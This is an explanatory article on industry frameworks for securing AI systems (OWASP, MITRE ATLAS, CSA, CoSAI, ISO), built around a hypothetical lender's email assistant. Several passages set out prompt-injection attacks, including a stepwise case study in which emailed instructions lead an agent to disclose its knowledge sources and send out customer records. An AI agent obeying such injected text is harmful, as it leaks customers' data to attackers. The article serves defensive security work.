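# Industry reference frameworks for securing AI systems, and how organisations align their own controls with them

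## What a security framework for AI systems contains

A security framework for AI systems is a published document that organisations use to protect these systems against attack and misuse. Some frameworks catalogue attacks and others catalogue safeguards; a few describe how a company should organise its security work or how an auditor should check it. Volunteer groups, industry coalitions, governments and standards bodies all publish frameworks, and following them is usually voluntary. Companies that adopt one usually have their own security rules already, so they compare these with the framework to find gaps. In this comparison, the published document is the reference framework, and the company's own safeguards, each with an owner and evidence that it works, are its internal control set.

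Much of the security of an AI product is ordinary software security, so OWASP's *AI Security Overview* treats AI security as an addition to an existing security programme and covers only threats to the parts unique to AI systems. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer organisation best known for its lists of web vulnerabilities. The addition is necessary for two reasons. First, a language model can treat text it receives as data as an instruction, even if its engineers didn't intend this. Second, a test shows how the model behaved under one set of conditions but doesn't prove that it will behave that way again. A new model version, a reworded prompt or an extra document source can invalidate earlier results.

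### A lender with an AI assistant

A hypothetical mid-sized lender wants an AI assistant for its loan officers. Its controls follow ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The standard lists 93 controls, which fall into four groups according to Amtivo, a certification company: organisational, people, physical and technological. An organisation has to adopt only the controls its risk assessment calls for, and it records its choice in a Statement of Applicability, according to ISMS Copilot, a compliance-software vendor. Before it had the assistant, the lender had already adopted controls including role-based access to customer files, a second login factor for staff, encryption of stored data, logs of who opened which file, a yearly review of suppliers, approval of software changes before release, and an incident response plan.

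The assistant has five parts. A supplier hosts the language model, and the lender reaches it over the internet. A system prompt, the standing instructions that users do not see, sets out the assistant's job. A search index covers customers' loan applications, payslips, bank statements and letters. A mail tool reads incoming messages and sends replies, and a service account holds the credentials for the index and the mailbox. The assistant sends routine replies without a loan officer approving each one, which makes it an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools.

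Renting the model transfers only part of the security work from the lender to the supplier. According to OWASP, the supplier runs the model and its underlying servers, but the customer is still responsible for the application, prompts, retrieved data, identities, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring.

### Threat, weakness, control objective, control, evidence

The lender decides that the assistant may send email only to approved addresses, which are those of the lender's staff and those it has verified for its customers. This rule can show the differences between five concepts that security documents use often but not always consistently.

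A threat is something that could happen and do harm. The *threat* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the wording "potential cause of an unwanted incident". In this example, the threat is that a fraudster emails the lender a message with hidden text telling the assistant to forward a customer's bank statements to an outside address. A vulnerability is a weakness that the fraudster could exploit. The assistant has two: the model may follow instructions in text that it should only summarise, and the mail tool accepts any recipient. Under NIST's *vulnerability* entry, flaws in an organisation's own controls also count as weaknesses.

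A control objective states what must be true but not how to achieve it, such as "customer data is emailed only to approved addresses". A control is the safeguard that achieves the objective. In this case, the lender sets its mail gateway, a server outside the model, to check each recipient against the approved list and hold back emails to any other address. NIST's *security control* entry describes controls as safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. NIST's *security control and privacy control* entry has a broader definition that includes policies, procedures and organisational structures, so a manager's monthly review of the approved list is also a control.

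Evidence is anything that lets someone else check a control. For the gateway, it could be the configuration file, the log of blocked messages, and the report of a tester who planted a malicious message and watched the gateway stop the reply. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) defines an audit as an independent, documented process for collecting evidence and judging it against set criteria.

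Suppose the developers had instead written "send only to approved addresses" into the system prompt. The objective would be the same, and the lender would have a control on paper. But the fraudster's text reaches the model through the same channel as the developers' text and may override it, which is why OWASP recommends enforcing access rules in the surrounding infrastructure rather than in prompts. The gateway is much better, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest customer who has an approved address. If his letter induces the assistant to send him another customer's file, the gateway will let the message through, and the lender will have leaked the data while meeting its objective as worded. An objective that each customer's data may go only to that customer would cover this case, but a simple list of addresses cannot achieve it.

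Security documents use the same terms in different senses. NIST collects more than twenty definitions of "threat", one of which equates it with the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event rather than the event itself. ISMS Copilot describes the annex of ISO/IEC 27001 as 93 controls and, a few lines later, as a list of control objectives. ISO/IEC 27000 used to supply a common vocabulary for this family of standards, but ISO (2026) describes the new edition as no longer a terminology document. The consultancy IsecT counts 12 remaining definitions and 65 deletions (*Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published*, 2026). Anyone comparing two frameworks therefore first has to find out what "control" means in each.

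### What there is to protect

Ordinary security programmes already cover databases, networks and laptops. An AI system adds the assets below, or gives familiar ones a new role.

| Asset | In the lender's case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The supplier's; the lender trains nothing | Someone leaks it, or alters it to change how the model behaves |
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces | On the supplier's servers | A thief copies them, or an intruder changes them |
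| Prompts and hidden instructions | The system prompt and the loan officers' questions | Outsiders read or rewrite them |
| Retrieved documents | Customer files and the index over them | A user receives a file he has no right to see, or planted text steers the model |
| Tools and credentials | The mail tool and the service account | The assistant does damage with powers it did not need |
| Outputs | Summaries and emails | Confidential data or a malicious link reaches the reader |

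The lender's older controls are most likely to fail on the retrieved documents, because they cover the original files but not the second copy held in the index. Role-based access restricts who can open the originals, but OWASP warns that such indexes rarely enforce the same document-by-document permissions as the system they draw on. A loan officer who cannot open a colleague's file might therefore get its contents by asking the assistant. Similarly, deleting a file does not automatically remove the fragments of it in the index.

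### Four recurring problems

In a prompt injection attack, text that an AI model reads as data makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into a chat (direct injection) or hide it in something the model will read later (indirect injection). The Record gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruitment system to approve the candidate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), criticises the usual defences for trying to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with real authority that an outsider can manipulate into misusing it.

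In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or rigged material in the data a model learns from, or in the documents it retrieves, so that the model later behaves wrongly. The planted material can be as little as about 0.001% of the data, according to slides by Vassilev of NIST.

Model theft means copying a model without the owner's consent, either by breaking in and taking the weights or, as the software company Red Hat describes it, by replicating the model through repeated queries. The owner loses the investment in the model, and OWASP notes that an attacker can also use the copy to prepare other attacks efficiently and without anyone noticing.

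Excessive permissions make every attack worse because they let the system do more than its task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* identifies three causes: functions the system does not need, access rights that are too broad, and high-impact actions without human approval. In its example, which is close to the lender's case, an AI assistant has to summarise incoming mail, but the plug-in its developer chose can also send messages. A malicious email makes the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plug-in that can only read mail, using a login with read-only rights, or requiring a person to review each draft and press "send".

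The lender cannot use the first two, because its assistant exists to send mail. The third would use up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. The assistant also has all three parts of what OWASP, crediting the programmer Simon Willison, calls the lethal trifecta: content that an attacker can influence, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out. Since filters will sometimes miss an injected instruction, OWASP advises limiting what a deceived agent can do, as the gateway rule does.

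### Five kinds of document

Security teams use threat lists to see what can go wrong. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026. It ranks the most critical risks of software that relies on large language models (LLMs) and includes attack scenarios and remedies. Lists like this are deliberately short, and OWASP recommends its own for quick awareness while warning that it is incomplete.

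A control catalogue lists the controls that should be in place. One example is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. An organisation can compare a catalogue with its own controls line by line, but with a threat list it first has to work out which controls would address each threat.

Profiles and overlays help an organisation that already uses a general framework identify which parts of it matter for AI. A profile prioritises the framework's outcomes for one technology or sector. An example is NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a companion to its general Cybersecurity Framework. An overlay selects controls from a general catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of system.

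A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assesses risk and improves, and concerns the machine only indirectly. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI. iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a catalogue entry for the standard, lists impact assessment, staff competence, internal audit, management review and corrective action among its contents. In principle, a company could do all of this diligently and still let its AI assistant write to any address, provided it had assessed and accepted the risk.

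The last part of a framework is an audit scheme, which sets out who checks compliance and under what rules. For ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27006-1 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies. ISO lists it under conformity assessment.

Actual documents can belong to more than one of these kinds. According to Mohandas, writing for the association Women in CyberSecurity, ISO/IEC 42001 has an annex with nine control objectives and 38 supporting controls, so it also serves as a small control catalogue. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free online guide of 384 pages, covers both threats and controls. OWASP also has the AISVS, a checklist for verifying AI applications at three levels. An auditor can test many things with it, but a checklist becomes an audit scheme only when someone also decides who may audit and what a pass means.

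### Who publishes them, who pays and who decides

OWASP's projects are volunteer communities. More than 170 selected authors write the AI Exchange in a public repository, where other people may propose changes, and anyone may reuse the text without asking. OWASP offers corporate sponsors visibility and a part in developing guidelines. One sponsor, Casco, sells security testing for AI agents. The sister project behind the Top 10 reported more than 30,000 members in September 2026, but this figure counts LinkedIn members, so it measures interest better than work contributed. In the same announcement, OWASP (2026) welcomed four new sponsors and printed praise for the list from several security vendors. None of this shows that sponsors influence the rankings, though companies that sell a defence against a risk benefit when that risk ranks high.

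The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a consortium of companies under the standards organisation OASIS Open. Its governing board approves official publications and oversees the budget. Each sponsoring organisation has one vote on the board, and the technical steering committee also has a representative there. Anyone may contribute text, but the sponsors mostly decide what is published under the coalition's name.

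NIST is a taxpayer-funded US government institute, and its publications are free. NIST (2020) encourages organisations to review its drafts during public comment periods, but the institute decides on the final text itself. It published its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as voluntary guidelines in January 2024 and finalised a revised edition in March 2025, with input from industry and academia. NIST (2025) intends the taxonomy as a common language for the field.

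Formal standards bodies work more slowly. National bodies send experts to the technical committees of ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and vote on the drafts. Membership fees and sales of standards fund the system, so readers pay too. The German standards body, DIN, charges at least 76.70 euros for the new overview standard, according to its *ISO/IEC 27000* (2026) page. The standard is 11 pages long by IsecT's count, while the previous edition had 34 pages and was free.

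Sector councils, such as the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council in the United States, bring together the firms and trade associations of one industry. Their members provide money and drafters, and the councils usually consult the government agencies responsible for the sector as they write.

These publishers also share text. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* describes the project's aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", and OWASP reports that it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, on AI security, and another 70 to prEN 18282, a draft European cybersecurity standard for the EU's AI Act. If these page counts are roughly right, a control that appears in both the AI Exchange and ISO/IEC 27090 may have the same authors, so the lender should be cautious about counting it as two independent recommendations.

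## Lists of attacks and weaknesses

OWASP's Top 10 lists are short and ranked. ATLAS, a database from the US non-profit MITRE, is much longer and unranked. It records the methods attackers use against AI systems and the evidence for each method.

### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

The Top 10 for LLM Applications is in its third edition. OWASP relied on practitioners' judgement for the earlier editions. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told the software security company ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first year with enough incident data to influence the ranking.

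OWASP again held a vote among practitioners, but it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort them into categories. The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders worried that a single noisy year of data could otherwise outweigh the judgement of hundreds of people.

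The ranks below come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells application security testing.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Text that the model reads makes it behave in ways its developers did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | The application reveals confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | The system does damage with functions, permissions or autonomy it did not need |
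| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | A model, dataset or software component from outside is faulty or malicious |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | An attacker corrupts what the model learns from |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Cheap requests trigger expensive computation |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A wrong but credible answer leads to a wrong decision or action |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Users extract material that the application hides from them |
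| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | The search index leaks documents or returns planted ones |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

The practitioner vote and the incident data differ most on misinformation, which ranks near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. Invicti suggests that many teams still think of misinformation as a person believing a chatbot's false answer, while newer systems act on such answers themselves. Misinformation rose two places in the list.

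Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the incident count would also be low if the risk were small, if victims rarely reported attacks, or if the classifiers counted data leaks caused by injected emails as Sensitive Information Disclosure.

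The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. Vulnerability databases list flaws that someone has found, whether or not an attacker has used them. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of similar size compiled by emmanuelgjr, has 7,725 entries and uses an even broader definition. It includes research demonstrations and a separate entry for each probe in a vulnerability scanner. These counts measure what people have found and published, and only loosely how often organisations suffer harm.

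The published weights, 75% for the vote and 25% for incident data, do not fully explain the order either. If OWASP had averaged ranks using those weights, prompt injection, which came first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, would average at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If both placed it second, it would average 2 and lead the list. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, perhaps vote scores in which prompt injection had a very large lead. The lender can rely on the list to show which risks experts take seriously, but it shouldn't treat the difference between third and fifth place as a measurement.

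### What changed since 2025

Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but agents with memory and file access had become normal by 2026. Unbounded Consumption rose four places according to Invicti's figures, although Invicti calls Excessive Agency's climb the biggest on the list.

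Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He argues that an AI system needs considerable autonomy to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it makes it less capable and less secure. His argument has some merit for systems that repair themselves, but the lender's assistant does not, and being able to email strangers would not help it do so.

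OWASP also rewrote the entry on Unbounded Consumption, which used to cover attacks that overload a service. It now covers attacks that run up the victim's costs, in which an attacker spends almost nothing on a request that triggers long reasoning or many tool calls. Limiting the number of requests is therefore no longer enough, and OWASP recommends spending caps and token limits. Tokens are the units of text by which suppliers usually charge.

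Improper Output Handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP widened it to include programs that automatically load links in a model's output. If the assistant's summary contains an image link with a customer's account number in the address, the program displaying it to the loan officer may request the image and so send the number to the attacker's server. The lender's mail gateway would not detect this because the number is not sent by email. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped only because those above it had become more urgent.

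The 2025 entry on System Prompt Leakage covered only the standing instructions. Hidden Context Exposure also covers descriptions of the available tools, policy text that the application retrieves, and anything else in the model's input that users do not see. According to Invicti, OWASP treats exposure mainly as an aid to other attacks, with severity ranging from informational to critical. Someone who learns how the lender's mail tool works can write a better injection, and a password in the hidden text would be a serious leak in itself. OWASP advises assuming that users can discover all of the hidden context.

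### OWASP's lists for agents and data

The LLM list covers the model as a component of an application. OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 for systems in which the model takes actions. More than 100 industry experts contributed to it, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025). The table lists the agentic entries beside the closest entries in the LLM list. The names of the agentic entries come from Tenable, FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*.

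| Agentic entry | What goes wrong | Closest LLM entry |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent tries to do | Prompt Injection |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Excessive Agency |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits the agent's credentials or access rights | Excessive Agency |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside component is faulty or malicious | Supply Chain |
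| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that nobody intended it to run | Improper Output Handling |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text stays in memory and affects later work | Data and Model Poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept false or altered messages from each other | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads through connected agents | Misinformation, in part |
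| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | Misinformation |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised agent acts against its original purpose | None |

These pairs are approximate. According to Invicti, Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption are the LLM entries that explicitly refer readers to the agentic list. Persistent planted text is harder to place, since the 2026 LLM list also mentions it under Prompt Injection. The lender has only one agent, so messages between agents are not a concern yet, but most of the other agentic entries apply.

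OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* also maintains a taxonomy of 21 data security risks for generative AI, with identifiers that begin with DSGAI, and publishes a companion guide on implementation. The list starts from the data rather than from the model or the agent, so it overlaps with the Top 10 entries on disclosure and poisoning. A company that adds up its findings from all three lists will count some weaknesses two or three times. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which links these risks to other frameworks, covers 51 entries from four lists, but because entries overlap, there are fewer than 51 independent dangers.

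### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE started ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) in 2020, modelling it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes the main parts of ATLAS. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or sending data out. A technique is a method of reaching that goal, and some techniques have more specific sub-techniques. Mitigations are defences against particular techniques, and case studies describe attacks as sequences of techniques.

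Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them, including Reconnaissance, Initial Access and Exfiltration, have a direct counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI: AI Model Access, which covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, and AI Attack Staging, which includes poisoning the target model and building a substitute model to practise on. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version of ATT&CK itself adds techniques focused on AI.

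Each technique has an identifier, a description, the dates it was created and last changed, the kinds of system it applies to, and a maturity rating. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), this rating shows how much evidence there is that attackers can use the technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident. A realized technique may still be rare or do little harm, so the rating cannot replace a ranking by risk.

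In September 2025, ATLAS contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. According to Vectra AI, the November 2025 version had 84 techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a MITRE project with companies including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The new material focuses on agents and language models. MITRE now releases a new version every month, so an audit or test plan that refers to ATLAS should record the version used.

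### One attack, step by step

An ATLAS case study from June 2025 describes a situation close to the lender's. Researchers at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, built a customer service agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, and modelled it on one that the consultancy McKinsey had built. The agent read a customer service inbox and acted on the messages. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, a copy of the ATLAS record on another site, divides the attack into 14 steps and links them to 12 techniques. The Cloud Security Alliance has published a first-hand account of what appears to be the same attack. The outline below gives each stage of the attack and the ATLAS tactic that fits it.

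1. Resource Development: the researchers wrote emails containing instructions for the agent.
2. Initial Access: they sent these to the inbox, which accepted mail from outsiders.
3. Execution: the agent read the text and followed the instructions.
4. Discovery: it emailed the researchers the names of its knowledge sources, one of which was a file of customer account owners.
5. Collection: the researchers sent another email, which told the agent to read that whole file.
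6. Exfiltration: the agent emailed them the customer records.

The researchers did not need to know the file's name in advance, because the agent supplied it. A defender who studies only the final leak would miss this earlier reply, which contains no customer data but gives the attacker what he needs for the next message. According to the account, anyone whose agent monitors an inbox should define exactly which addresses can reach it. This would help protect the lender against strangers, but not against a customer or an attacker who has taken over a customer's mailbox.

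Zenity attacked its own imitation of a real system, so the case shows that the method works but not that attackers commonly use it. Zenity also helped MITRE write the agent techniques that ATLAS added in autumn 2025, and in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Zenity's co-founder praised the high rank of Excessive Agency. Zenity's researchers probably know the subject well, but part of the agreement between OWASP and ATLAS on the importance of agents may come from Zenity itself.

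### The lender's leak in both systems

Suppose the lender had not yet set up its mail gateway, and a fraudster's email made the assistant forward a customer's bank statements to an outside address. An analyst could classify the event like this.

| Stage | ATLAS | OWASP LLM list | OWASP agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster's email reaches the assistant | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
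| The assistant obeys the hidden text | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
| It retrieves the statements | A technique under Collection | Excessive Agency | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| It emails them to the fraudster | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |

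In the LLM list, one event falls under three entries because injection is the cause, excessive agency lets it do damage, and disclosure is the result. An analyst who has to choose one label could defend any of them. The list is still enough for the lender's managers, who want to know which well-known risks apply to the assistant and which to spend on first.

The ATLAS version is more useful to the people who test and monitor the assistant, because they can replay the sequence and look for a place to interrupt it. PromptRiskDB links the injection technique to guardrails that filter inputs, guidelines that tell the model to refuse unsafe requests, and training that aligns the model with its developers' intentions. These make the technique less likely to succeed but do not rule it out. PromptRiskDB gives the last stage a maturity rating of "realized" and links it to a mitigation covering the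 permissions of the agent's tools, which is where the lender's gateway fits. It rates the first stage "demonstrated" and links no mitigation to it. A customer inbox has to accept messages from outside, so the lender must rely on controls at the later stages.

### "We comply with the OWASP Top 10"

Companies could put this sentence in a sales brochure or a supplier questionnaire, and the lender might want to write it about its assistant. But an organisation can comply only with a requirement, which it can either meet or fail. "Prompt Injection" is a danger, so the lender cannot meet it. The lender also cannot truthfully claim to be free of it, since OWASP expects attackers to fool the model sometimes.

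The wording also leaves out the edition of the list. Suppose the lender had dealt with System Prompt Leakage in 2025 by removing every secret from its system prompt. On 3 August 2026 the corresponding entry was expanded to cover tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. If these contained a password, the lender's claim would have become doubtful that day, even though its assistant had not changed. A short list is also limited because a risk ranked eleventh may still be the one that harms a particular company.

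Each entry in OWASP's list comes with mitigations, and an assessor can check some of them. For Excessive Agency, where the remedy is to remove needless tools and permissions, an assessor can list the assistant's tools, compare them with its tasks and find any that it doesn't need. For Sensitive Information Disclosure, Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP arranges the mitigations in tiers so that companies can introduce them gradually. These tiers are already fairly close to a set of requirements.

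Someone still has to decide how much restriction is enough. Two lenders could both report that they had "minimised permissions" when one had restricted the service account to the relevant customer's files and the other had only removed the account's right to delete files. OWASP's AISVS checklist is a better starting point for such an assessment.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) shows how much more than a threat list is needed for a repeatable assessment. It starts from a fixed version of ATLAS, which it describes as "not an assessment pipeline". For each control, it specifies what evidence an assessor should inspect, such as a configuration file or a scan report, and how to score it from 0 to 3. People then decide which controls contribute to which ATLAS mitigation. From these scores, a program calculates how feasible each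 attack technique is, also from 0 to 3, and always gives the same result for the same evidence and rules.

Huang and colleagues tried this on five open-source AI projects, then recalculated the results as if a chosen group of controls had the highest score. In KServe, software for running models, the number of techniques with the lowest feasibility rose from 2 to 9, and an overall index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184. The worst-case risk did not change, because some techniques depended on controls outside the chosen group. A company that had strengthened only the controls on its checklist could report real progress while its most dangerous weakness remained. The scores are not probabilities of attack, and the researchers do not claim that a good result means compliance with any outside certification scheme.

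The lender could use the OWASP list similarly, by naming the 2026 edition and recording, for each entry, whether it applies, which control addresses it, and how someone tested that control. For Excessive Agency, the lender would record the gateway rule and the evidence that it works, which an outsider could check. However, the lender would have written these requirements itself, so a customer or regulator would need to read them before deciding how much to rely on the result.

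## Control catalogues written for AI systems

If the lender adopts a control catalogue, it no longer has to write its own requirements, and outsiders can look up what it has agreed to do. The main AI catalogues were built in different ways. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) extended its catalogue for cloud computing, and CoSAI built its Risk Map around the parts of an AI system. OWASP's AI Exchange starts with threats and works towards the controls that address them, while OWASP's AISVS lists statements for an assessor to test.

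### The AI Controls Matrix

CSA released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. It has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Much of the matrix has little to do with AI because it includes nearly everything in CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which lists the titles in an earlier version, has entries on clean desks and cabling, and 21 on encryption and keys.

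Each entry has an identifier, a title and a "control specification", usually one or two sentences long. Many specifications follow one formula: establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain policies on some subject, and review them at least once a year. Others are very short, such as AIS-11 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), whose full specification is "Establish security boundaries for agents." CSA is right to call such entries control objectives. It suggests methods for meeting them in the implementation guidelines and lists an auditor's checks in separate auditing guidelines.

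CSA classifies every objective in five ways, so that users can filter the spreadsheet. The descriptions below follow the security company Tripwire.

| Classification | What it records | How the lender could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | Whether the objective is specific to AI, shared by AI and cloud systems, or for cloud systems only | Start with the AI-specific ones, which its older controls are least likely to meet |
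| Applicability and ownership | Which companies in the supply chain are responsible | Separate its own work from its supplier's |
| Architectural relevance | The layer concerned: physical, network, compute, storage, application or data | Give each objective to the right team |
| Life-cycle relevance | The phase concerned, from preparation and development to retirement | Set aside those that matter only while someone is training a model |
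| Threat category | Which of nine threats it addresses, such as data poisoning or model theft | Find the objectives for a threat it already worries about |

The first filter is convenient, but a lender that looked only at AI-specific objectives might assume that its older controls still worked and overlook the search index, where role-based access can fail.

### Five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) page defines five roles, and CSA publishes separate guidelines for each.

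| Role | What the company does | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model Provider | Develops, trains and distributes the model | The supplier |
| Cloud Service Provider | Supplies the infrastructure underneath | Whoever owns the servers, possibly the supplier |
| Orchestrated Service Provider | Supplies a platform that connects and governs models | Nobody, unless the lender buys a platform for building agents |
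| Application Provider | Builds an application for end users | The lender |
| AI Customer | Uses AI services, platforms or applications | The lender |

The lender appears twice because it buys the model and builds the assistant itself. If it had bought a finished assistant, the vendor would be the Application Provider and would take on most of the design work. The lender would still have duties as a customer, since CSA addresses much of its guidance to "all actors".

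Objective STA-05 in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) covers how responsibility for controls is divided between a company, its suppliers and its customers. Under the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the auditor confirms that a company adopting the matrix has mapped every objective in it to its internal framework. For each objective, the company must record whether it owns the control, inherits it from a supplier or leaves it to its customers, and why.

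### The Model Security controls

The Model Security domain, which has 13 controls, most clearly distinguishes the matrix from its cloud predecessor. Two controls cover securing the training pipeline and scanning model files, and three cover documentation. Two more address adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts inputs to make a model fail. Three concern the model file: checksums that reveal changes, digital signatures that prove its origin, and storage formats that cannot hide malicious code. The last three cover monitoring the model's performance, preparing for its failure, and assessing the risks of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

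The lender can carry out only some of these itself. For training pipeline security, the auditing guidelines distinguish companies that merely use a model from those that adjust one or train their own. If a company merely uses one, the auditor checks whether it investigated the supplier, for example by reading its contracts, certificates and audit reports. Under the guidelines, the auditor also confirms that the company verifies the model with checksums and signatures before deploying it. But the lender can't do this, because it reaches its model over the internet and never receives the file, so it would have to rely on the supplier's word. It can, however, monitor the assistant's performance and notice when the supplier's model starts to behave differently.

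The auditing guidelines also appear to contain an editing error. The six steps under Model Documentation are identical to the six under Model Signing, and they tell the auditor to examine how the company verifies signatures. An auditor who followed them literally could pass a company that had no model documentation. CSA tells auditors to apply professional judgement, and a competent auditor would notice the error, but a program that assessed companies from the published text might not detect it.

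### What changed from version 1.0

Version 1.0 had 243 objectives. Bregkou dates the Model Security domain to version 1.0, and all 13 titles are already in the list that Open Security Architecture gives for version 1.0.3, although Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists the domain among the additions in version 1.1. In version 1.1, CSA revised the specifications to match version 4.1 of the Cloud Controls Matrix, which added, removed and moved entries in several domains.

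The newer version has one fewer entry in identity and access management, one more in logging and one more in incident management. The other domains have a net increase of three. One of the new entries is Incident Records Management, under which a company keeps a secure record of past incidents and looks for patterns in them.

The renumbering matters more to anyone who has already mapped their controls to the catalogue. AIS-09 was Output Validation in version 1.0.3 and is Input Validation in version 1.1. IAM-18 used to cover permission to modify a model's output and now covers an agent's access to tools. If the lender's records say only "meets AIS-09", that entry became wrong in June 2026 even though nobody had edited it. The lender should record the version beside every identifier.

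The package also includes a questionnaire for self-assessment and CSA's own mappings to other frameworks.

### CoSAI's Risk Map

Google developed the Risk Map as part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) and donated the data to the coalition in September 2025 (CoSAI, 2025). The map has four linked tables, which CoSAI describes as components (the building blocks of an AI system), risks (such as data poisoning), controls that can reduce those risks, and personas (the roles that people or companies play). The map sorts the development life cycle into four groups: data, infrastructure, model and application.

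Most of the information in these catalogues is in how they link each control to risks and to the companies responsible for it. Google's own version links secure-by-default tooling, which means using software and hardware that are safe without extra configuration, to the risks of data poisoning, tampering with a model's source, tampering with its deployment, and theft of the model. It assigns the control to companies that create models, and to companies that use them only if they store models themselves. The lender stores no models, so it can skip this control and give that as the reason.

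For each risk, Google's *SAIF Risk Map* also describes where the risk enters the system, where it becomes visible and where someone can reduce it. These points can be far apart. For example, tampering with a model's source enters when a developer fails to protect the code, the training software or the weights. If nobody finds it then, it becomes visible only in how the model behaves during use. The lender might therefore notice the problem first but be unable to fix it, because the supplier is responsible for the remedies, such as access controls on the code and an inventory of models.

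CoSAI stores each table as a YAML file, a text format that both people and programs can read. It suggests loading the files into compliance software or into automated checks that run whenever developers change a system. It also provides an explorer that displays the risks and controls for a chosen persona. Omar Santos, a co-chair of CoSAI's governing board, also recommends starting from the persona, in a four-phase method that CoSAI has publicised.

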